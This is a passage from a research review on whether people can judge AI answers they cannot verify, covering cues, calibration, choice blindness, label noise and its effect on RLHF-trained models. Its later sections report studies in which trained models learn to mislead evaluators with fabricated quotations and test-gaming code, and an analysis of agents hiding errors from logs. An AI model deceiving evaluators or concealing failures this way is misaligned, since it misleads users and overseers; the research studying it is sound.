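These percentages are rough because different AI graders agreed only moderately on which responses were inappropriate, and grading errors probably pull the results towards 50%. The graders also counted agreement with doubtful moral views and self-assessments, so not every case concerns a fact. Still, the results suggest that people favor both true answers and answers that agree with them, and that on Arena these preferences roughly cancel out when the user is wrong.

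### When following a cue beats guessing

Voters who can't check an answer can have good reason to rely on surface cues, so doing so isn't always a bias. A careful response may be longer because it shows each step, and a well-informed one may cite better sources.

Whether a cue helps depends on how often it favours the right response. Let c be the share of discriminating pairs in which the response with more of the cue is the right one. A voter who always follows the cue is right with probability c, so following it beats guessing whenever c is above 50%. If the voter follows the cue in a share f of cases and guesses in the rest, the accuracy is:

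0.5 + f × (c − 0.5)

If a cue is right 60% of the time, someone who follows it in half of all cases and guesses at random in the rest will be right 55% of the time. Someone who knows enough to be right 80% of the time would do worse by following the cue.

We can also work out what makes a cue useful. Suppose that right responses cite a source with probability a and wrong ones with probability b, independently of each other. The voter picks the response with a source and guesses if both or neither have one. The voter's accuracy is then:

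0.5 + (a − b) / 2

A cue such as a cited source helps people choose only if correct answers have it more often than wrong ones. If 60% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones cite a source, a voter who picks the answer with a source, and guesses when both or neither have one, will be right 65% of the time without knowing anything about the subject.

A confident tone can be a good or a bad cue by this measure. When Zhou and colleagues asked AI models to indicate how sure they were on multiple-choice questions, 53% of the confident answers were right, compared with 32% of the hedged ones. If we pair one confident answer with one hedged answer and assume that their errors are independent, the confident answer is the right one in about 71% of the pairs where exactly one is right. (The hedged answers may have come from harder questions, in which case the advantage on a single question would be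 smaller.)

The same calculation gives a very different result for the experiment by Hosking and colleagues. If we count a response as right when the researchers found no factual error in it, an authoritative response paired with a cautious one would be the right one only about 30% of the time. A hidden instruction set the tone, so a confident tone was no longer a sign of what the model knew. Complex language would have been a slightly useful cue, right about 59% of the time, but the crowdworkers' judgements of error hardly depended on it. Both estimates are uncertain because few responses were checked.

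Some evidence suggests that layout carries information too. If voters' taste for formatting only misled them, removing its influence should bring Compar:IA's ranking closer to the results of capability tests. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the ranking of 38 models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of what AI models can do. The correlation was 0.72 for the original ranking, 0.70 after they adjusted for formatting, and 0.64 after they also adjusted for length and language. These differences could be due to chance, so they don't prove that formatting is a sign of quality, but they also don't support the idea that the adjusted ranking is more accurate.

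Cues may also explain part of Arena users' 74% accuracy on mathematics questions. Someone who can't follow a derivation may still prefer the one with more steps and be right more often than not. The accuracy would then depend on how the models wrote at the time as well as on the voters' ability.

### How a useful cue stops working

Models trained on votes can learn to produce whatever voters reward. In the example with sources, suppose training leads models to cite a source in 95% of both right and wrong responses. Then a and b are equal, so a citation no longer helps separate right responses from wrong ones, and a voter who follows the cue is right 50% of the time, down from 65%.

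A model may add sources mainly where its answer would otherwise look weak, and those answers are more likely to be wrong. If 60% of right answers cite a source but 80% of wrong ones do, a voter who picks the answer with a source, and guesses when both or neither have one, would be right only 40% of the time. That is worse than guessing every time.

Some cues are harder to add to a wrong answer than others. An AI can easily add bold text to one, but finding a real source that supports it is harder. Voters benefit from this difference only if they open the source, which is a way of checking the answer.

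An extended version of Zhou and colleagues' trivia experiment gives some idea of how people react when a cue becomes unreliable. Participants answered 50 questions and learned after each one how their decision had turned out. When the AI was confident only about right answers and hedged only on wrong ones, people made the right decision 97% of the time. For another group, the AI was confidently wrong on five of the first 20 questions. These participants relied on its confident wrong answers 73% of the time. In the later rounds, when its tone was reliable again, they made the right decision only 86% of the time.

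They were slow to adjust even though they got feedback after every question. Voters who can't check which answer is right get no such feedback from voting, so they may keep following a cue long after it has stopped being reliable.

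## Do people know when they cannot tell?

A "don't know" option improves accuracy only if voters have some sense of which of their choices are guesses and use the option on those. Suppose a voter picks the right response in 70% of discriminating pairs. If they answer "don't know" on a random half of these pairs, the remaining votes are still 70% right, and the developer has half as many votes.

### Calibration and discrimination

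To measure this, researchers ask people how sure they are of each choice and then check the choices against gold labels. They look at two things:

- Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy. When a well-calibrated voter says "70% sure" about 100 choices, about 70 of them are right.
- Discrimination is whether people are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. (It describes the person, whereas "discriminating pair" describes the two responses.)

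A person can do well on one and badly on the other. Imagine three voters who each judge 100 discriminating pairs and get 70 right:

| Voter | On 50 of the pairs | On the other 50 | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 70% sure, 70% right | 70% sure, 70% right | 0 points | 0.50 |
| Ben | 90% sure, 90% right | 50% sure, 50% right | 0 points | 0.74 |
| Clara | 95% sure, 90% right | 85% sure, 50% right | 20 points | 0.74 |

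The calibration error is the average gap between how confident voters were and how often they were right. AUC ("area under the curve") measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly picked right choice came with more confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 means no discrimination and 1 means perfect.

Anna is perfectly calibrated, but she is just as sure of her wrong choices as of her right ones, so nobody could use her confidence to find her 30 mistakes. Ben's and Clara's confidence separates their right choices from their wrong ones equally well. If they voted only on the 50 pairs they felt surer about, 90% of their votes would be right.

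But suppose the instructions tell them to answer "don't know" whenever they are less than 80% sure. Ben abstains on 50 pairs and is right on 90% of the rest. Clara is never less than 85% sure, so she votes on every pair and stays at 70%. She could benefit from abstaining but is too overconfident to do it. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) gives a more extreme example: someone who is 100% sure of every right answer and 99% sure of every wrong one discriminates perfectly between them but is badly calibrated.

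### How sure people are of an AI's answer

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 people one AI answer at a time and asked for the probability that it was right. Some participants saw multiple-choice exam questions and others saw trivia. Most participants had no special knowledge of the exam subjects, so they were in much the same position as people choosing between two answers they cannot check.

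When the AI gave its usual explanations, people could tell its right answers from its wrong ones only a little better than chance (AUC 0.59 to 0.60). On the exam questions, they also thought the AI was right more often than it was. The AI models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better (AUC 0.75 to 0.78), so the models' explanations left out much of the information in those probabilities about likely mistakes.

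The AUC roughly implies that if these people saw one right answer and one wrong answer, and picked the one they had more confidence in, they would be right about 60% of the time. This estimate mixes answers to different questions. Two conflicting answers to the same question may be easier to judge, because people can tell that at least one is wrong and where to look for the mistake.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. The shortest versions gave only the answer and how sure the AI was, in about nine words. People were more confident in answers with long explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUC 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none).

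Longer explanations could therefore make a "don't know" option less useful, if voters who read two detailed responses feel surer of their choice without being more accurate. The experiment didn't test this directly, because people judged single answers. It also used older models, and the researchers chose the questions to include many that the models were unsure about. The models got between 37% and 50% of the questions wrong. Current models make fewer mistakes on such questions, but their remaining mistakes may be harder to notice.

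The same study contains some evidence that people's doubts are useful. After rating the AI's answer to an exam question, participants gave their own answer. They kept the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, the AI had been right only 39% of the time, compared with about half overall, so they tended to overrule it where it was more likely to be wrong. But their own answers to those questions were right only 33% of the time, so they would have done better to keep the AI's. Answering "don't know" is a better way to report this kind of doubt than giving a different answer.

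People seem to be better at judging their own work. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), participants took a test and rated their confidence in each answer. Their average AUC was between 0.70 and 0.75 in the groups that worked without AI, with an AI assistant, or with an assistant and feedback on their thinking. This may be because people notice when they get stuck or start guessing while solving a problem, but don't get that warning when they read a finished explanation.

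The gap between 0.60 and 0.75 is hard to interpret because the two studies used different questions and AUC depends on how good people are at the task. A vote between two AI answers probably falls somewhere in between, because the voter makes the choice but didn't work out either answer.

### Votes that people did not recognise

Researchers also study people's insight into their choices by secretly swapping a choice and seeing whether the person objects. Psychologists call a failure to notice the swap "choice blindness". In the original experiment, people chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice while looking at the face they had rejected. They pointed out only 13% of the swaps at the time.

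Wu (2026) adapted this to AI answers in *Aligning to Illusions*. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of responses from a public dataset that Anthropic had collected for RLHF. For half of the pairs, a new page after the vote showed one response, described it as the participant's choice, and asked for a reason. On four of these pages, this was actually the response they had rejected. The page didn't label the response "A" or "B" or show the other response.

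Participants pointed out 9% of the 200 swaps (95% confidence interval 6% to 14%), and 39 of the 50 participants pointed out none of their four. The reasons participants gave for choices they hadn't made were about as long as their genuine reasons and took about as much time to write.

One prompt asked why Lucifer is called the morning star. A participant chose the response that linked the name to the planet Venus. The next page showed the other response, which called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised that response for its "specific and accurate information". A written reason is therefore weak evidence that a voter could tell which response was right. Wang and colleagues required their annotators to justify every choice, and those justifications may be weak evidence too.

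The 91% figure probably overstates how many swaps people missed. Wu counted a swap as noticed only if the participant explicitly wrote that this wasn't the response they had chosen, so criticising the response didn't count. Overall, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine people who had never objected described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards.

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, found that people often notice a swap but say nothing. In their main experiment, 41 people chose between photographs, and the researchers swapped eight of each person's choices. Participants objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. The researchers later told them about the swaps and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing every pair. Participants identified 84% of the swaps, including 83% of those they had not objected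 to, and rarely picked pairs that had not been swapped. Ten participants had never objected, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

People probably remember a photograph better than a paragraph about an unfamiliar topic, so Wu's participants may well have missed more swaps. Grassi and colleagues found that people objected more often when they were surer of their original choice, which suggests that at least some of the swaps people let pass involved choices they had never felt strongly about.

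These results don't measure whether people vote correctly. The pairs in Wu's experiment had no gold labels, and someone can make a sound choice and then forget which response it was. If the pair had been about the coat, a voter who knew the tax rule would probably have objected to seeing 22.61 euros presented as their choice, while one who had liked the friendlier tone might not have. Swapping responses to factual questions could help separate these two kinds of voter, but Wu didn't try this.

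### Votes with no opinion behind them

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some people who choose between two AI answers may have no preference. RLHF assumes that people have a preference and that the question brings it out. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt both assumptions, drawing on survey research going back to the 1960s. The political scientist Philip Converse found that when people answered the same political question months apart, many of their answers were close to random. Many seemed to have no opinion, and people without one may answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

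Other judgments have some basis, but people form them on the spot from whatever catches their attention. One annotator rated the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 out of 100 once and 54 another time. The reply could seem balanced or evasive, and the rating may have depended on which impression came first.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for non-attitudes in two existing datasets. In the first, they found 44 cases where someone rated the same exchange at least 15 points apart, and they classified 25 of these as non-attitudes. One person rated a simple reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. But the researchers selected these 44 cases because the ratings were inconsistent, so the figures can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are among all ratings.

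In the second dataset, people rated how harmful prompts were. When two prompts asked for the same thing in different words, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

The researchers then split the annotators by consistency. The more consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. Removing the less consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. If inconsistency were only random error, removing them should have made little difference to the average.

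There are other possible explanations for this result. The scale stops at 100, so someone who rates nearly everything as very harmful has little room to be inconsistent. Some close majorities would also flip by chance with fewer annotators. And a changed verdict isn't necessarily a better one. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering people this way would improve a reward model.

The argument applies only partly to factual questions. A guess about the coat resembles a non-attitude, since the voter has no basis for choosing but has to answer. Asking again later would expose some of these guesses, but not the voters who take 19% of the label price every time, because they are consistently wrong. A filter for consistency would keep these voters and might remove others who were right more often than not.

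People may have some idea which of their choices are unreliable. When participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged the same pairs again, they repeated their "much better" choices more often than their "slightly better" ones. But with only 75 comparisons, the difference could easily be due to chance, and it doesn't show whether the "much better" choices were more accurate.

### Noticing that a question has no answer

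Better evidence that people know when they cannot tell comes from questions that nobody can answer. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) gave 126 people six questions each. Some were school mathematics problems, half of which were missing a necessary number. Others were common-sense questions with or without a definite answer. People first marked each question as "Answerable" or "Not definitively answerable", then either answered it or explained what was missing.

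According to the researchers' statistical model, there was a 96% probability that participants recognised the unanswerable questions more often than chance. They were better at recognising the answerable ones, mainly in mathematics. Spotting a missing number took them about as long as solving a complete problem.

These conditions were favourable. Participants had seen examples of both kinds of question beforehand, so they knew that some would have no answer. The researchers also left out 43 people who failed an attention check, and those people would probably have done worse.

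People who did answer an unanswerable question had often assumed the missing information. For example, when asked "Who is the prime minister?", they might name the prime minister of the country they lived in. Someone who makes such an assumption may feel no doubt, and so would have no reason to choose "don't know".

When voters can't tell which of two AI answers is correct, they usually lack knowledge rather than details in the question. If the question about the coat left out the tax rate, most people would probably notice that they couldn't work out the tax. But it gives both the price and the rate, so someone who doesn't know the rule can multiply them, get 22.61 euros and see no sign that anything is missing. The study shows that people can notice a gap in a question, which is probably easier than noticing a gap in their own knowledge.

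### How people use the option to abstain

Totakura, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations*, gave freelance workers a real chance to abstain. The workers sorted 3,000 texts from each of three collections into categories and entered 0 if they were unsure:

| Texts | Categories | Average accuracy | Left unlabelled |
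|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer complaints about financial products | 6 | 78.6% | 7.9% |
| News articles | 4 | 74.1% | 3.4% |
| Film plots | 4 | 56.5% | 3.0% |

People abstained least on the film plots, where they would have abstained most if they mainly did so when they would otherwise have been wrong. They put at least 40% of the plots in the wrong genre, about 13 mistakes for every plot they left unlabelled. For the complaints, they made only about two mistakes for every abstention.

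Film genres are partly a matter of interpretation, which may explain some of this. Someone who reads a plot as a drama has no obvious reason to hesitate, even if the gold label is "comedy". Some of the gold labels are also doubtful. One news item reported that currency traders were pessimistic about the dollar. Nine workers filed it under business and one under sport, and nobody entered 0. The gold label was world news, so all ten counted as wrong, though "business" looks like a good answer.

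Within the complaints, people did abstain more often on harder items. *Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention* (Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan, 2026) reanalysed the labels that ten workers had given to 2,999 of the complaints. The study trained a computer program to classify the complaints and sorted them by how uncertain the program's classifications were. Workers abstained about 3% of the time on the tenth of complaints with the lowest uncertainty and about 17% of the time on the tenth with the highest.

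This is the closest of these findings to a "don't know" button, because the workers could abstain on any item and decided for themselves when to. But Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan measured how hard the complaints were for a program, which may differ from how hard they were for a person. They also used the correct categories in place of the workers' own labels, so we can't tell from their results how many mistakes the workers avoided by abstaining. Even on the hardest complaints, the workers chose a category more than four times out of five.

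Voters comparing AI answers might abstain less than these workers did, because AI answers usually include an explanation of why they are right, while the complaints came with no argument for any category. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident. Abstention also varies from person to person. The ten workers read the same complaints, but one labelled about 75% of them and another about 97%.

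## What do mistaken votes do to the model trained on them?

A reward model can tolerate a lot of guessing by voters, but when many of them make the same mistake, the model learns that mistake as if it were a real preference.

### Random mistakes

Suppose a voter would choose the right response with probability p, but a random share ε of votes go to the other response by accident. The right response then wins with probability:

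(1 − 2ε)p + ε

If 80% of voters would choose 19 euros for the tax on the coat and 20% of votes flip, 19 euros gets 68% of the votes. Its lead in the Bradley–Terry scores shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75. The answer most voters would choose keeps the higher score as long as fewer than half of the votes flip. If half flip, every pair splits evenly and the votes contain no information.

Guessing does half as much damage as reversing the same number of votes. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models an annotator as either judging a pair carefully or tossing a coin. Half of the coin tosses give the same vote as careful judgement would, so tossing a coin for 40% of pairs has the same effect as reversing 20% of votes.

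The formula uses the same flip rate for every pair. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) argues that the rate depends on the content and on how the two responses compare, and this can change the result. Suppose 10% of votes flip on nine pairs out of ten, but on the tenth pair the wrong response is so tempting that 80% flip. The average flip rate is only 17%, but on the tenth pair the right response gets 32% of the votes instead of 80%, so the reward model learns the wrong order for that pair.

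### A shared taste for polish

Now suppose that nobody votes by accident, but voters value polish more than correctness. They give a response 1 point for being correct and 1.5 points for being polished:

- Polished and right: 2.5
- Polished and wrong: 1.5
- Plain and right: 1
- Plain and wrong: 0

A neatly laid out answer of 22.61 euros has a half-point advantage over a bare answer of 19 euros, so people choose it with probability σ(0.5), or about 62%. The reward model trained on these votes learns to score it higher.

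A polished response with the correct answer, 19 euros, still scores highest, so training doesn't push a chatbot that knows the tax rule towards the wrong answer. The problem is questions the chatbot can't answer, where polish alone earns it 1.5 points. If polish is easier to learn than tax law, most of the early improvement in its score will come from polish.

Once every response is polished, only correctness separates them. If polish doesn't make mistakes harder to spot, the right response would then win 73% of the time, and votes would become more informative again. If polish reduced the weight of correctness from 1 to 0.2, the right response would win only 55% of the time.

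### How training magnifies a small majority

A chatbot trained on these scores gives the polished wrong answer far more than 62% of the time, because training rewards the higher-scoring response each time.

Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the chatbot's original behaviour, and a number β sets its strength. In theory, training multiplies the odds of one response over another by e^(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their scores. The table shows what happens at β = 0.1, a common setting, if the chatbot starts out equally likely to give either response:

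| Case | Votes for the response | Score gap | How often the trained chatbot gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slight lean | 53% | 0.12 | 77% |
| Polished wrong response against a plain right one | 62% | 0.50 | 99% |
| Right response, with 20% of votes flipped | 68% | 0.75 | over 99.9% |
| Right response, with no flips | 80% | 1.39 | over 99.9% |

Flipping 20% of the votes makes almost no difference here, but a shared taste for polish makes the chatbot wrong nearly every time. The slight lean comes from *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which considers biases caused by annotators' condition when they judge. Annotators who work under the same conditions can share such a bias, and a shift from 50% to 53% would be hard to notice in the votes.

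Real training doesn't reach this theoretical optimum, and a reward model has to generalise from a limited number of votes instead of fitting each pair exactly. Experiments are needed to measure how much random voting errors affect the trained model in practice.

### How many votes are mistaken?

Published estimates of the share of mistaken votes mostly fall between 20% and 40%. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) collects several of them. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended test questions, 19% to 37% of crowdworkers' choices disagreed with the reference judgement.

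A more recent estimate comes from *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), which used a program to find suspicious labels among the 321,600 comparisons in HH-RLHF, the public Anthropic dataset that Wu used. The program flagged 39% of them. Wu's 50 participants agreed with the dataset's labels only 56% of the time, and Anthropic's researchers had agreed with its annotators 63% of the time.

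These figures measure disagreement, not error. Many of the prompts have no right answer, so a flagged label may only reflect unusual taste. Even where there is a right answer, two people disagree more often than either is wrong. If each is independently wrong on 25% of pairs, they disagree on 37.5%. The error rate of at most 26% on Arena's mathematics questions is a better guide to factual errors, although many of those users could check the answers.

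### Experiments with flipped votes

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of random error in *AlpacaFarm*. They simulated crowdworkers cheaply with 13 annotators, each an AI model with its own instructions, and flipped 25% of the votes to imitate human inconsistency. They trained chatbots on these votes, on real human votes, and on the votes of a single, more consistent GPT-4 judge.

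With the human votes and the noisy simulated votes, the chatbots improved at first and then got worse, even though their reward model scores kept rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation. It happens because a reward model is only an approximation, and a chatbot trained against it for long enough starts to produce answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly. Dubois and colleagues saw no such decline with the consistent judge.

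People then compared the resulting chatbots with an older OpenAI model. The chatbot trained on the noisy simulated votes won 43% of comparisons, no better than the 44% it had won before this training. The one trained on the consistent judge's votes won 50%. So random flips can do harm even though they don't change the order of the responses. But the chatbot trained on human votes won 55%, and those votes were inconsistent too, so noise can't be the whole explanation. The simulated votes may have reflected different preferences from those of the people who judged the final chatbots.

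Gao and colleagues varied the flip rate in small steps. They treated the scores of a large reward model as the truth, corrupted its choices, and trained a small model on them to summarise posts and hold conversations. They measured how often the trained model beat its untrained version:

- Below 30% noise, each extra ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points.
- Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points.
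- At 45%, training still helped slightly.
- At 50%, where the votes were pure chance, training made the model worse.

Most estimates for real datasets therefore fall at noise levels that are tolerable, but not far from those that are very harmful. Gao and colleagues also found that three types of noise did about equal harm. But none of the three was biased towards a particular kind of response, so this finding doesn't apply to mistakes caused by a shared preference for polished answers.

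A newer experiment also found that reward models tolerate a lot of random error. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced some or all of the training labels with random ones and tested the reward models on RewardBench, where chance is 50%. The models scored 80% with a quarter of the labels random and 72% with three quarters random, though at three quarters they scored only 55% on the weakest of the four test categories. With all the labels random, the overall score was 53%.

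### Damage that accuracy doesn't reveal

The usual check on a reward model is its accuracy, meaning how often it picks the same response as the annotators on pairs left out of training. Wu found that this check is insensitive to flipped votes. He trained two reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on the HH-RLHF dataset and flipped between 0% and 50% of the votes. Flipping 10% lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The smaller model's accuracy stayed above 61% with 30% of the votes flipped.

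The gap between the scores shrank much sooner, halving at 16% flipped labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. The formula for random flips predicts something similar, with the gap halving at about 15% flipped labels when 95% of voters agree and at about 25% when they are almost evenly split.

It also mattered which pairs Wu corrupted. When he flipped the 30% of pairs with the largest score gaps, most of the signal survived. When he flipped the 30% with the smallest gaps, he nearly destroyed it in both models. Voters who can't tell which response is right probably make many of their mistakes on pairs that look close, so an average error rate may understate the harm. (The gaps came from a reward model, though, and a pair that is hard for a person may look easy to a reward model.)

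The correlation between the smaller reward model's scores and response length also rose as more labels were flipped, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them flipped. At that point the labels contained no information about which response was better, but the reward model still favoured long responses.

Wu used the reward models to select the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. With half of the labels flipped, the selected responses were no better than random picks, yet the scores from the reward model that selected them kept rising as it had more responses to choose from. A developer who looked only at those scores would have thought selection was working. Wu judged quality with the reward model trained on the original labels, so the experiment measures lost agreement with the annotators and does not directly measure lost correctness.

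### Mistakes that follow a pattern

*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) tested more realistic mistakes. It used small AI models in place of voters to judge larger models' responses on mathematics, database queries and general instructions. A small model that misunderstands one problem tends to misunderstand similar ones, so its errors are less random than coin tosses.

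The larger models first learned from imperfect example answers, also written by small models. They then trained on the comparisons with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the chatbot directly, without a separate reward model. This second stage brought little or no improvement, and some models got worse. When Ye and colleagues replaced the comparisons on mathematics problems with perfect ones, DPO worked well.

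When comparisons were unreliable, DPO helped only if a strong penalty kept the model close to its starting point. But the starting model had learned mistakes from the example answers, and the penalty also stopped it from unlearning them. Gao and colleagues found that a stronger penalty generally didn't help. The results may differ because Gao and colleagues tested random errors, which give a model a less consistent pattern to exploit.

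Ye and colleagues got better results from the same kind of comparisons by using them to correct the example answers. A judge compared each example with an alternative from the model. The researchers kept the preferred answer in the dataset and trained a fresh model on the result. This can work as long as the judge is right more than half the time. In one case, a person had described a "random forest" as a forest missing from maps, and another worker replaced this with the model's correct description of a machine learning method.

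That example comes from a follow-up with human workers, who had 30 to 60 seconds for each comparison. DPO worked better with their votes than with the small models' votes. Ye and colleagues concluded that the workers could still judge these fairly simple responses well under time pressure. The follow-up therefore provides little evidence about voters who lack the knowledge to judge at all.

### When training makes wrong answers more convincing

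Most of the errors in the experiments so far came from AI models or statistical formulas. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied what happens to human judges when a model trains on imperfect feedback.

One task was reading comprehension. The AI picked one of two possible answers to a question about a long passage and argued for it. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could look at the passage, but it was around 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), too long to read carefully in that time. The other task was programming. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases. In both tasks, evaluators earned more money for correct judgements.

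Wen and colleagues trained the models with three different rewards. For reading comprehension, one reward model came from about 38,700 Chatbot Arena comparisons and another from human judgements of similar arguments. For programming, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests, because the students also relied on a few simple tests. The evaluators then judged the models' outputs on 250 questions per task from before and after training, without knowing which was which:

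| Reward used in training | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena votes (reading) | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Judgements of similar arguments (reading) | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Two easy tests (programming) | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In all three cases, the models became more convincing while their accuracy barely changed. To make the last column a fair comparison, Wen and colleagues included only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

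A lack of effort doesn't explain the result. Evaluators used their full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The result also didn't come from a few easily misled evaluators, since 76% of them made more mistakes after the model was trained with the Arena-based reward.

After training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were more coherent and came with better-looking evidence. Before training, they were often inconsistent, and in some the model began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. When asked about the effects of free access to research journals, the trained model invented quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree. The trained model also wrote a program that passed every test its evaluator wrote but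 only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

The trained models also made evaluators on the reading task more likely to say they were 100% sure that a wrong answer was right. A "don't know" option would not have caught those mistakes, because the people who made them had no doubts.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with a reward for correct answers. These models gave more right answers, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading task, the reward did not improve the explanations, which were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often chose "unsure" although the payment scheme discouraged it. On the programming task, evaluators became more confident and better calibrated. The control suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than the training method alone,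 made the other models misleading. It also shows that people can fail to recognise an improvement when a right answer comes with a poor explanation.

The evaluators judged one output at a time, so the results don't carry over directly to pairwise comparison. The models were small even for 2024, with about 7 billion parameters, and a stronger model might have earned the reward more easily by being right.

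### A failed replication

More seriously, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found faults in the experiment's code that made misleading behaviour much more likely (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*).

During training, the software cut the passages to about 480 tokens. Chandna and colleagues estimate that this left too little text to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward model's input didn't include the passage. Because the chatbot usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't identify it, training could reward almost nothing except persuasive argument. On the programming task, the software also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

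Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Arena-based reward, but gave both models the full passage. They also switched to a newer chatbot that could read longer texts and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they kept the newer chatbot but removed most of the passage again, accuracy stayed close to chance.

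They didn't repeat the study with human evaluators, so we don't know whether the repaired model's remaining wrong answers would also have been more convincing. They tested only one of the three rewards. They also accept that in general, training on people's approval creates an incentive to mislead them, and note that this has happened in products trained on users' feedback.

Wen and colleagues said they had left the passage out deliberately, because people with little time can't check a long text either. But the published paper didn't mention the omission, and it presented the training as standard practice. The experiment is better evidence on the narrower question of what happens when the reward contains almost no information about correctness, much as when a voter doesn't know the tax rule. In the repaired version, the chatbot became more accurate. That version resembles a more ordinary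 case, in which the reward is imperfect but still favours right answers. The harm from mistaken votes may depend largely on which of these cases a question falls into.

### Judging only what is visible

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses mathematically what happens when people see only part of what an AI did, fill in the rest with their own beliefs, and vote for whatever then seems best. An AI trained on such votes learns to make its behaviour look as good as possible.

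Any behaviour then has two averages: its true value, J, and its apparent value, J_obs. The difference between them comes from people's errors:

J_obs − J = average overestimate − average underestimate

Lang and colleagues compare the behaviour that looks best with the behaviour that is best, and define two ways in which the former can go wrong:

- Deceptive inflation: people overestimate the AI more, and its behaviour looks better as a result of training. The definition doesn't require any intention to deceive.
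- Overjustification: people underestimate the AI less, but its behaviour is actually worse. The AI has paid too high a price to make a good impression.

By their theorem, training produces at least one of these two problems if the best-looking behaviour isn't truly the best and the truly best behaviour doesn't look the best. The best-looking behaviour then has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best one, so its J_obs minus J is larger. The equation allows this only if people overestimate the best-looking behaviour more, underestimate it less, or both.

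One of their examples is an AI agent that installs software while the user sees only a log. Suppose an installation succeeds half the time. A success is worth 10, a failure with a visible error message is worth −5, and a failure with a hidden message is worth −6, because the user discovers it later. If the agent shows its errors, its true and apparent average values are both 2.5. If it hides them, its true average value is 2.

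But the user doesn't know what an empty log means. Suppose the user thinks there is a 25% chance that it conceals a failure and a 75% chance that the agent never tried, an outcome worth 0. To the user, an empty log then appears to be worth −1.5, and hiding errors appears to be worth 4.25 on average. Training favours hiding errors, which is deceptive inflation. It would favour showing them only if the user were more than 83% sure that an empty log conceals a failure.

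Overjustification can arise when users are too suspicious. If a successful installation normally produces no message, a user may assume that the agent skipped it. Training then favours long logs that prove the work was done, even if the user would rather not read them.

A voter comparing two answers about the coat can read every word of both but can't tell whether the tax is right. The same mathematics applies if we treat correctness as the hidden part. The voter estimates from the text how likely each answer is to be right, and training raises that estimate. Presenting the wrong answer of 22.61 euros convincingly would be deceptive inflation, and adding three paragraphs of unnecessary working to a correct answer would be overjustification.

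The theorem doesn't give the size of either problem. It assumes unlimited votes, perfect training, people who vote consistently with their beliefs, and beliefs that stay the same however the AI behaves. In practice, users misled by empty logs would become more suspicious of them. In the extreme case, where a user reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the AI behaves, apparent and true value would be equal on average.

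Developers could in principle correct for what people can't see. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations based on the software examples. Ordinary RLHF never produced the best behaviour, while a version that took the person's beliefs into account produced it in three simulations, once partly by luck. In the fourth, the votes were compatible with several goals, and the program learned a wrong one. The correction also required knowing the person's beliefs exactly. In the coat example, a developer would need to know how likely each voter thinks it is that a confident explanation is wrong.

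## Can more votes make up for voters who cannot check?

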